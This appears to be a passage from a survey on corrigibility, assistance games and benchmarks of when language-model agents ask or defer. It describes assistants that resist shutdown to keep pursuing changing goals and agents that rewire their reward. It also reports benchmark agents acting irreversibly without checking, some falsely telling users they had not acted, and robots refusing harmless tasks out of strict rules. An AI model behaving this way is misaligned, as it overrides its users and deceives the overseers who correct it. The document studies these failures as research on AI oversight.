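The farm assistant poisons the wells because it learns a goal that fits the woman's choices at 20 bags and applies it at 20,000. Some researchers would fix this by keeping the assistant's uncertainty as wide as the evidence warrants. Others would give it a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The proposals also address different failures, since an assistant can stop deferring either because it has correctly learned what someone wants or because it is sure of something false.

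### A written goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward function, tests the robot in a few places, and adjusts the function until the robot behaves well there. They propose that the robot treat her reward function as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of where she tested it:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·V(w̃; w))

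Here w̃ is the reward she wrote and w is a candidate for the reward she meant. V(w̃; w) is how well a robot that follows w̃ does in the test environment, as measured by w, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior over w by Bayes' rule. If two candidates give the same reward to everything that can happen in the test environment, what she wrote is no evidence for one over the other.

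In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and it later comes across lava. She never mentioned lava, so the robot's belief about it is still its prior. Suppose it thinks each square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses two squares of lava, and the detour loses 6 points. A robot that follows the written reward goes straight across, because that reward gives lava no weight. A robot that averages over its beliefs also goes straight across, because the average is zero. Their method instead has the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards. The direct route could lose 20 points and the detour loses only 6, so the robot takes the detour.

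They concede that the same robot would also walk around a pot of gold, and expect that using these beliefs well will depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. If the designer answers that lava is bad, the robot takes the detour and loses 6 points. If lava is neutral, the robot crosses it and scores 0, and if it is good, the robot gains 20. The average is 4.7, compared with 0 for crossing without asking, so a question here would be worth up to 4.7 points.

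The method would also have helped on the farm. Suppose the assistant considers three goals equally likely, under which x bags of fertilizer do no damage, 0.00005x² points of damage (the truth) or 0.0005x². At 20 bags, the damage is at most 0.2 points, so the woman's past choices hardly distinguish between them. With 40,000 bags available, the results are:

| How the assistant plans | Bags it buys | Value to her |
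|---|---|---|
| By the goal with no damage | 40,000 | −40,000 |
| By the average of the three goals | 2,727 | 2,355 |
| By the worst of the three goals | 1,000 | 950 |
| By the true goal | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Averaging is enough to avoid disaster here because the possible harms are much larger than the possible gains. With lava they canceled out.

When a robot plans for the worst case, its choice can depend on which act it scores as zero. Suppose act A is either 10 points better than act B or 1 point worse. If the robot scores B as zero, the worst case for A is −1, so it chooses B. If it scores A as zero, the worst case for B is −10, so it chooses A. The designer therefore has to pick a reference point, such as the robot's starting state or its typical behavior in testing. Typical behavior worked best in an initial comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity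 between their test and training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several ways to build the cautious plan, including comparison with a chosen baseline.

In simulations, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. The method did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that recognized only grass, dirt and the target. The robot considered only rewards that are weighted sums of its raw measurements, and the classifier's labels cannot be written that way.

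Inverse reward design still needs a prior that includes something close to the truth. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidate goals need not have the same form as the written reward, so a designer can write a simple reward while the robot considers richer goals. But someone has to supply those candidates. The method therefore protects against one kind of false belief, which comes from applying a goal outside the situations it was designed for. It doesn't keep an assistant deferring on questions that the evidence has settled, although each new kind of situation raises new questions for it to ask.

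### When two sources disagree

Another sign that an assistant may be wrong is a conflict between two sources of evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. The assistant doesn't know whether she misreports her wishes or gives in to temptation.

Bayes' rule handles a conflict between her choices and her words badly if the assistant trusts both too much. Suppose her choices suggest a 95% probability that she wants cake, 4.99% pasta and 0.01% toast, while her words suggest 95% toast, 4.99% pasta and 0.01% cake. If the assistant started with no preference among the three, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling makes it 93% sure that she wants pasta.

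Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the assistant fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions instead. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, turns each source into a reward function, then simulates behavior in which a random share of the examples comes from an agent that follows one reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the other. It fits a single reward function to these examples and repeats the process with new shares to build the distribution.

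They prove that every reward in this distribution leads to behavior that is a mixture of the two original behaviors. An agent that optimizes any of these rewards therefore does no worse, by the true reward, than the worse of the two original behaviors. If both sources imply that Alice wants soap used on the dishes, every reward in the distribution does too, so the assistant doesn't have to ask about soap.

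This is a drawback if both sources are wrong in the same way, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried a variant that combines the sources feature by feature. It can take its weight for cake from one source and its weight for toast from the other. In the simulated kitchen, when one source strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast and both mildly favored pasta, the original method made dough and the variant kept the flour. Which was right depends on how wrong the sources can be, and the researchers describe a trade-off between learning from the sources and protecting against their errors. Both methods were better than the alternatives at keeping one strongly worded reward from outweighing the other, but they sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough.

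The method restores uncertainty when an assistant would otherwise be confidently wrong, but only if its sources conflict. It does not prolong deference once the sources agree.

### Goals that change

In the original assistance game, θ never changes, so every answer brings the assistant closer to having nothing left to learn. If the person's preferences drift, old answers go out of date.

Suppose the garage assistant clears out old magazines every month, with the same payoffs as for a box, so it discards them without asking only when it is more than 96.7% sure that the owner doesn't want them. She says she doesn't, but there is a 1% chance each month that she changes her mind in either direction. After n months without news, the probability that her answer still holds is

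½ + ½ × 0.98ⁿ

This is 97.1% after three months and 96.1% after four, so the assistant asks again by the end of the fourth month and keeps asking at similar intervals for as long as it works for her.

Allowing for change also helps an assistant recover from a belief that has become false. Suppose an assistant thinks a woman either likes meat and picks it for 80% of her lunches, or avoids it and picks it for 20%. She has meat at 240 of the 300 lunches it sees, then gives it up completely. Each lunch with meat multiplies the odds that she likes it by 4, and each one without divides them by 4, so an assistant that assumes fixed preferences needs 180 meatless lunches before it considers the two possibilities equally likely. One that allows a 1% chance of change per lunch is never more than 99% sure of what she will want next, and after about four meatless lunches it considers it more likely that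 she avoids meat.

The designer has to choose the rate of change. If she sets it too high, the assistant asks needless questions, though these lose only about 3 points a year in the magazine example. If she sets it at 0.1% a year, the assistant goes more than 30 years without asking.

Preferences that a person is still forming have a similar effect. Someone who has just retired may not know whether she would rather live by the sea, so the assistant can't find out by asking. If she will know after a year of retirement, the assistant has a reason to keep her current house until then, however quickly it learns other things. But this reason disappears if the assistant can predict her decision, as a very capable one might.

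Giving the assistant a reason to keep asking does not also give it a reason to accept shutdown. In the earlier three-goal example, people achieved a value of 0.6 on their own, and an assistant that stayed on achieved 1 minus its loss from learning. Suppose these values are per year, and half a year's value is lost each time the assistant has to learn a new goal. If goals change every ten years, staying on is worth 0.95 a year, compared with 0.6 after shutdown, so the assistant resists shutdown to follow the changes. It would prefer shutdown only if goals changed more often than once every 15 months.

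If the assistant can change what the human wants, it may gain by steering her toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Whether it gains depends on whether the designer defines its objective by her present preferences or her later ones.

People may need to keep revising an assistant's goal even if their preferences are stable. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell concludes that optimizing any fixed but incomplete statement of preferences leads, under fairly general conditions, to arbitrarily large losses. One theoretical remedy is to minimize the system's impact. The other is a dynamic incentive protocol, in which people update the objective as the system runs. This protocol works only if the system lets people make the updates.

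### Preferences with gaps

Benavoli and colleagues proposed representing a person by several utility functions, so that she can say she is unable to rank two options. In one of their examples, an option scores 9.47 on one function and 3.05 on the other, while a second option scores 9.10 and 8.88. Neither scores higher on both functions, so the person keeps both options. She rejects a third option, which scores 7.25 and 1.79, because the first scores higher on both functions.

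This kind of gap can survive learning. Suppose the assistant knows both of the human's utility functions exactly, and she sometimes makes mistakes. If a new option is better than doing nothing on both functions, asking her can only lose value, so the assistant should act. If the new option is better on one function and doing nothing is better on the other, asking her leads to one or the other, and the average result falls between them on both functions. Asking is then not worse on both functions than either acting or doing nothing, so the assistant has no reason to bypass her even though it has nothing left to learn.

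The assistant also has no positive reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues state that a fully informed assistant always has a better alternative than deferring to a person who errs, but they explain that their results hold only where one option is strictly better. In the remaining cases, the assistant is undecided. They also consider a rule under which an option is acceptable only if it is the best on at least one function. Under this rule, the assistant never asks, because asking amounts to an average of two options, which is never the best on either function. So incomplete preferences permit deference after learning, but a designer has to add a rule that makes the assistant ask when it is undecided. Incomplete preferences also don't correct false beliefs, because the assistant can be just as wrong about two functions as about one.

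### Ranking the order to stop above the task

The proposals so far leave the assistant's willingness to stop dependent on its beliefs about what the person wants. Benavoli and colleagues also consider building obedience into the objective. Suppose the assistant earns the value of its tasks, plus a bonus γ if it obeys her about shutdown. The bonus has to be larger than anything it could gain by ignoring her. If each task is worth up to 10 points, a bonus of 25 is enough when it has two tasks left, but with three it could gain up to 30 by staying on. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but then all obedient plans would be worth infinity and the assistant couldn't choose between them.

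One proposal gives each plan an obedience score and a task score, and compares the task scores only when the obedience scores are equal. This is called a non-Archimedean utility, meaning that no number of small gains in the task score can outweigh a gain in the obedience score.

One proposal is for designers to build in the obedience score by hand instead of learning it from people's choices. If the data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the assistant will learn only which outcome people chose more often. It will then always try to shut down or always try to stay on.

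Strict ranking is much harder to apply to vaguer rules. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because driving always risks killing someone. They think a shutdown order is more manageable because it is clear and people can plan for its consequences, as an airline does by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. The same problem could still arise if the robot wasn't sure it would receive the order. If walking to the kitchen had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking its radio, a strict ranking would keep it out of the kitchen.

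Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a longer ranking. The assistant has five objectives, in this order:

1. wait for the person's approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. say only true things;
4. avoid changing what can still be achieved, using a version of attainable utility preservation;
5. do the task well.

He combines them in a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights large enough that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and an irreversible act always scores at least half the maximum penalty. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy his conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the top objective and acting without approval scores −1, which gives waiting a 146-point advantage, while everything that could favor acting adds up to at most 145. The assistant therefore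 waits whether it is 60% or 99.999% sure of what the person wants, and whether or not it is right.

Nayebi motivates the design with an impossibility result about five conditions for corrigibility from Soares and colleagues: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent shutdown, doesn't cause it, builds only agents that meet the same conditions, and otherwise pursues its goal. He proves that no single reward function can secure all five in every environment where shutting down earns nothing, some disasters earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any real reward. In these environments, an agent that maximizes reward will rewire itself, and will refuse to shut down whenever it expects to earn more by continuing.

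Nayebi's weighted sum is a single number, so the result doesn't show that the objectives have to be separate. His assistant defers because one term directly rewards waiting. The one-round game in which he proves exact corrigibility also has no action for changing the reward. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi adds a term that penalizes the assistant for changing its own objectives or getting a person to change them. As defined, this term seems to penalize an assistant that notices a fault in its objectives and persuades a person to fix it.

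The ranking makes the assistant less useful, because it has to wait for approval of everything. It would phone the garage owner about every box, and it would let the toddler in the self-driving car stop the trip. It also doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can do net harm and that an assistant can do good without being corrigible. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the person stops the assistant whenever the act looks worse than shutdown given what she knows, and that being switched off is not harmful in itself. Tong's warehouse operator meets the first condition and still approves the grab, because she can't see the broken bracket. The truthfulness objective doesn't require the robot to mention the bracket, since staying silent isn't lying. Only the lowest-ranked objective, doing the task well, gives it a reason to tell her.

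Nayebi also considers an assistant that has learned its objectives imperfectly. In one round, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times its error. The constant and the error both depend on the weights. If each of the top four objectives can be off by δ, and the errors add up, no choice of weights brings the bound much below 50δ. With an error of 1% in each, the bound would allow a failure about half the time. This is a worst case. A designer could reduce the error by hard-coding the objective about waiting, which depends only on what the assistant did.

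The guarantee for many rounds is much narrower. It requires the gaps between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor, and no set of weights can satisfy this unless the discount factor is below 1/11. For example, the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that values next week half as much as this week. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

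### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves the original system unchanged and adds a layer that decides when to involve a person. At each step, the system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the person oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. She can't override an agent that plays, so her control depends on its willingness to ask.

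Both players learn from experience. Suppose they share a reward in which a safety violation loses 20 points, asking loses 1 and overseeing loses 1, and her oversight always prevents the violation. If the proposed act has a 50% chance of causing one, the average payoffs are:

| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −10 | −11 |
| Agent asks | −11 | −2 |

The agent and the human do best if the agent asks and the human oversees, unless the chance of a violation is below 10%. Then they do best if the agent acts without asking and the human trusts it. The agent can learn this from a record of what went wrong, without a prior over the human's goals.

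Overman and Bayati prove two guarantees. The first assumes that any gain a player makes by changing its own behavior raises a shared quantity by the same amount, and that being asked is a burden to the person. Under these assumptions, if the agent gains by asking less, the person can't be worse off, because the shared quantity rises and the rest of her payoff can only improve when the agent bothers her less. The second guarantee is that, with a suitable shared reward, there is a safe pair of plans that uses the least possible oversight, and neither player can gain by switching to another safe plan.

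But the players may not find that pair. In the table, it is also stable for the agent to play and the human to trust, because either one loses a point by changing alone. A larger penalty for violations doesn't fix this. The agent learns to ask only if the human already oversees more than 10% of the time, so a designer would want the human to oversee more often than that from the start.

Overman and Bayati tested the method in a small grid where the agent's usual route crossed lava. The simulated overseer didn't know the goal and picked a random action that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava and proceed without asking elsewhere, and it reached the goal without a violation. They also tested the method on office-style tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with a language model in each role. Training reduced safety violations, though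 no human acted as the overseer.

The agent keeps asking after it has learned because the underlying system never improves. Near the lava, the overseer can always do something that the agent can't. If the system could learn to walk around the lava, the agent would have no reason to ask, just as an assistant has none once it has learned someone's goals. An agent also keeps a false belief if its reward doesn't record the harm. For example, an agent that nobody penalized for polluting wells would learn to buy fertilizer without asking.

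### Adding to the uncertainty argument or replacing it

Inverse reward design, combining conflicting sources and allowing for change all give the assistant more to learn. They keep the main advantage of the uncertainty argument, that the assistant asks when asking helps the person and stops when it doesn't. But the assistant still relies on its own beliefs to judge when asking helps, which is the argument's weakness. Nayebi's ranking replaces the uncertainty argument. His assistant would wait even if it knew θ exactly, so its deference is no longer evidence that deferring is good for anyone.

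Benavoli and colleagues combine the two. The order to stop comes first, and below it the assistant plays an ordinary assistance game, in which it can act without asking when it is confident. The hundred boxes that the garage assistant was 99% sure about show what this gains and loses, with 1 point lost per call and 30 per box of letters, as before. Suppose the owner notices as soon as the first letters go missing, and orders it to stop and ask about the rest:

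| What the assistant does | One box holds letters | Ten boxes hold letters |
|---|---|---|
| Discards all the boxes, and takes her order for a mistake | −30 | −300 |
| Waits for approval of every box | −100 | −100 |
| Discards without asking until she orders it to stop | −80 | −121 |

Obeying her order is never the best policy here, but it limits the loss when the assistant's belief is badly wrong, and she doesn't have to approve every box from the start. It works because the damage happens one box at a time and she can see it early. If the assistant could send the whole garage to the dump in a single trip, her order would come too late, and only waiting for approval would save the letters.

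## What implemented assistants and language-model agents do

The garage assistant is hypothetical. Researchers have built a few assistants that plan under uncertainty about a person's goal, but they have mostly measured how much these assistants help. Most tests of whether a system holds back before an action it can't undo involve language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. Developers don't normally train these agents as players in an assistance game.

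### Building a house without seeing the plan

In the game behind *AssistanceZero*, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. She sees the plan as a transparent overlay, while the assistant sees only the site and what she does there. The finished house is θ. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They share a reward of +1 for every block placed or broken that brings the site closer to the plan, and −1 for every one that takes it further away.

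The method extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching through the positions they lead to. An assistant can't search in this way directly, because it doesn't know what the person will do next or whether a block is right. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from everything that has happened so far. For each cell of the site, the network gives a probability for every type of block the plan might have there. The search draws the person's next acts from the network's predictions and scores each step by averaging over possible plans:

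estimated reward = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × p(θ | history), summing over θ

Here a_H is the person's action and a_R is the assistant's. If the network gives a 60% chance that an empty cell should be stone, placing stone there scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At 45%, it scores −0.1. In each branch of the search, the person's simulated action is added to the history and changes the predictions. The search can therefore account for what the assistant will learn by watching her, which a robot with fixed average rewards can't do.

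The paper first tested assistants with a simulated person, on houses that they had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the person placed or broke | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common trial-and-error method, has to learn both what the person wants and how to act on it from the same noisy reward. Most of the blocks it places early in training are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped the best version somewhat. The paper warns that with this change, the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could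 place the blocks itself.

The assistant's inferences depend on its model of the person, and the paper compared eight such models. Assistants trained with simulated people who were almost perfect builders or noisily rational did worst when paired with other models of people. Much of the theory assumes that people are noisily rational, but that model poorly represented people building houses. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions.

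Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitating assistant, and with an experienced human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitating assistant was a fairly weak comparison because, although it learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, it had only nine sessions of an expert helper to copy. The paper didn't test an assistant trained on people's ratings, partly because it is hard to rate a single step such as moving left.

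These results concern only helpfulness. Anyone can break a wrong block or replace a missing one from an unlimited supply, so a mistake wastes time but does no permanent damage. The assistant can't ask questions, and the person has no off switch. The closest thing to deference in the game is the assistant's response to correction. In one session, the assistant built the walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others. It treated her action as evidence about θ, as the theory says it should, though the true plan was always a house of the kind it had trained on.

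### Steering a robot in one move

Lazarski and Fisac study corrections that an assistant misreads. In their toy-block example, a robot that initially gave a 25% probability to the person wanting the first shape built the second one, whatever the person did. Their improved robot models the person as someone who expects to work with an ordinary goal-inferring robot and knows that it sometimes errs.

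With the paper's reward of 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, and β = 1 for the imagined partner, the person's next block has these average values:

| What she wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the second shape could build it with a block on top or at the side, but only the block on top makes her goal clear. The improved robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the first shape. If she always chooses the better option, its belief in the first shape rises from 25% to 100%. If she is noisily rational, it rises to 86% with β = 5 but only to 40% with β = 1, in which case the robot still builds the wrong shape.

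The person also has to choose with the robot in mind. If people who want the second shape always put their block at the top, the improved robot averages 2 points. If they think only about the blocks and put theirs at the side half the time, the improved robot mistakes half of them for people who want the first shape and averages 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary robot. They can avoid this mistake by choosing the top, though, while people who want the first shape cannot avoid the ordinary robot's mistake.

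Lazarski and Fisac call their robot corrigible because a person can steer it to any of her goals from any starting belief, but their example doesn't include shutdown. The method requires each goal to have its own signaling act, so there can't be more goals than acts. In the Minecraft game, a player has over 20,000 acts, most of them unavailable at any moment, and the number of possible houses has about 400 digits. The results come from calculations on the block example, without human participants.

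### Learning by trial over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives guarantees for a person and an assistant who play many separate rounds. In each round the person sees her current θ and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. Suppose that each month the garage owner puts a box either by the door or on a shelf, and the assistant keeps it or discards it. The assistant records results separately for each place and learns by trial which response earns more there. It needs no prior, list of goals or model of the person. The person has the harder task of working out a good pair of plans for the two of them and changing her own plan rarely, so that the assistant can keep up.

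The paper proves that the two players' total reward over T rounds is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds goes up sixteenfold, or fourfold if the players agree on a code beforehand. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

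The bound is very loose for a real household. If each player has ten acts and the constants hidden in the formula are 1, it guarantees nothing until after more than 600 million rounds, even ignoring its logarithmic factor. The paper says the dependence on the number of acts may be improvable.

This guarantee isn't about option preservation either. The rounds are separate, so the assistant's actions in one round don't remove options from the next, and it can lose at most 1 point per round. The assistant learns that discarding letters is bad by discarding some. It can do this because it sees its payoffs, which are hidden from it in the original assistance game. The person's preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions. The paper shows that learning has fundamental limits when preferences do respond to those actions.

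### Why a language-model agent is not such a player

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to give answers that people rate highly, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. None of these stages requires the model to keep probabilities over what its user might want. *AssistanceZero* argues that the last stage discourages models from asking questions or hedging, because raters judge one reply at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise attributes models' poor handling of uncertainty to their learning mainly to answer, and not to judge when they need to ask.

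A language model may still represent uncertainty about its user's goals, because predicting what someone will write next often requires guessing what they want. But its training doesn't make the choice between acting and asking depend on that uncertainty in the way that the incentive to defer, Δ, depends on the assistant's posterior.

*AssistanceZero* sketches a form of training that would reward useful questions, but leaves it to future work. The messages of a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a task description that only the user's side can see. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the task got done. Since the reward would come at the end of the conversation, a question that led to a better result would increase it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant takes a more direct approach, comparing the value of a question with the burden on the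 user when it replies.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models trained to follow instructions often settle on one reading of an incomplete request and give a confident wrong answer. When told to ask, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing fact. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model with two extra rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the right answer. The second rewards asking when the request is ambiguous and penalizes it when it isn't. Their model beat the strongest earlier method on three sets of questions about tables, passages and general knowledge.

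The first of these rewards resembles the expected information gain discussed with fully updated deference, but it measures only how much a reply helps with the answer. It doesn't measure what a mistake would destroy, and wrong answers about a table don't destroy anything.

### Trash or permanent deletion

In an assistance game, whether an agent asks before acting should depend on how reversible the action is. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in her downloads folder, and there is a 2% chance that she wants to keep a certain thumbnail. If losing it for good has a utility of −30 to her, permanent deletion loses 0.6 on average. If she can restore it from the trash for a loss of 1, moving it there loses 0.02 on average. If asking loses 0.2, the agent should ask before deleting the file permanently but move it to the trash without asking, even though its belief about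 what she wants is the same in both cases.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on this sort of choice. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 48 pairs, the two scenarios are meant to differ in one feature. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate at which models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, and making the result visible to other people hardly changed it.

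The models respond to reversibility in the direction the theory predicts, at least when someone shows them an action to judge. But the evidence is fairly thin. Only 12 pairs test reversibility, and they come from three families of scenarios. In 13 of the 24 pairs on reversibility and stakes, something else also changed, such as whether the task could succeed.

Agreement with people's judgments is weak evidence that a model weighs the right things. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looks for words suggesting risk or missing information. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

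The models' answers also shifted with the format of the question. Across five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. An assistant that calculated the value of asking from its beliefs about the user would have no reason to change its answer when the options were reordered. Unstable answers are therefore good evidence that a model doesn't make this calculation, though a model could give stable answers without making it.

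### From judging to acting

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and an explicit option to ask the user, but without the proposed action. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40% to 6.7%.

Probably only a small part of the drop comes from models choosing safer actions, which they have less need to ask about. The models called the tool from the original proposal in 60% to 84% of episodes. Two reviewers checked a sample without knowing which model had made each call, and estimated that about 95% of these calls carried out the intended action. But the two settings differ in several ways, including whether anyone mentions permission, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference matters.

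When a model asked a question, it generally used the answer. Pochampally replied to each question with a plain yes, and the model went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. Other questions offered an alternative or asked about timing, and a yes to those often didn't give the model the information it needed.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments and tested 17 models on them as agents. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change gives it a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, conflicting instructions or a tool that fails. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models went ahead correctly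 81% of the time and held back correctly 59%.

About half the pairs ask for a change to the environment, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest ask only for a report. An assistance-game player should be more careful with the changes, because they are often harder to undo. But the models held back correctly in 58.5% of the cases that asked for a change and 61.8% of those that asked for a report, and they refused about equally often in both. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models don't treat a change to the environment as a reason for more restraint. This doesn't contradict Pochampally's finding about paired judgments, because Liu and colleagues compare different tasks, and some changes are easy to reverse. When asked, a model may judge a permanent deletion to be riskier and still not hold back more often in its own work.

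Agents sometimes pointed out a problem only after taking an action they should have delayed. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook but gave contradictory instructions about the new booking. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Suppose the old flight is worth 100 to the user, a better one is worth 110, and she has an 80% chance of getting it. Canceling first is worth 88 on average, while checking first is worth 108 because she keeps the old flight if she can't get the better one. The robot that makes the pie crust before asking about the filling acts in the right order, since it needs the crust whichever filling the user wants.

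However, checking for a seat is only partly a matter of goals. The agent is missing a fact about the airline, and a robot with a fixed objective would also gain by checking first. Of the eight kinds of trigger in the benchmark, missing details, ambiguous actions and conflicting instructions bear most directly on what the user wants. The best model scored 53% on ambiguous actions. On average, models did better when a tool was missing or broken.

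Agents often had the information they needed to stop. When the reason to stop came up partway through a task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in the output of a tool. Three models tried to send a simulated transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the account balance was too low. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have held back, models took the action and then told the user that they hadn't. Value-of-information arguments apply to agents that change their plans when they learn something relevant, and these agents often didn't.

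Better task performance didn't consistently bring more restraint. The rate of correct restraint rose by 13 points across successive Claude models and by 22 points across successive Gemini models, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. Within each model, success on the version of a task that called for action was, if anything, associated with slightly less success on the version that called for restraint.

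### Caution by rule

When Pochampally gave three of the same language models cases with an explicit policy on when to ask, they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models made no mistakes on 17 decisions from a simulated shop with written policies.

A rule is therefore the more dependable way to make current agents cautious. A developer can tell an agent to ask before every permanent deletion, and the agent's deference then no longer depends on what it believes about the user, much as in Nayebi's ranking. The usual drawback is that a rule ignores how useful asking would be. The agent will ask about a thumbnail that nobody wants, and it may not ask before an act that the developer forgot to list.

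Even without a written policy, some of the models' caution looks more like a rule than a calculation. In 12 of the pairs, the proposed action stayed the same but the user no longer asked for it. For example, she asked the agent to review her calendar for conflicts, and the agent proposed moving a meeting. The models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in 8 of the 12 cases most of them still thought the agent should go ahead. They seem to have considered whether the user would mind, as the assistant has to in an assistance game.
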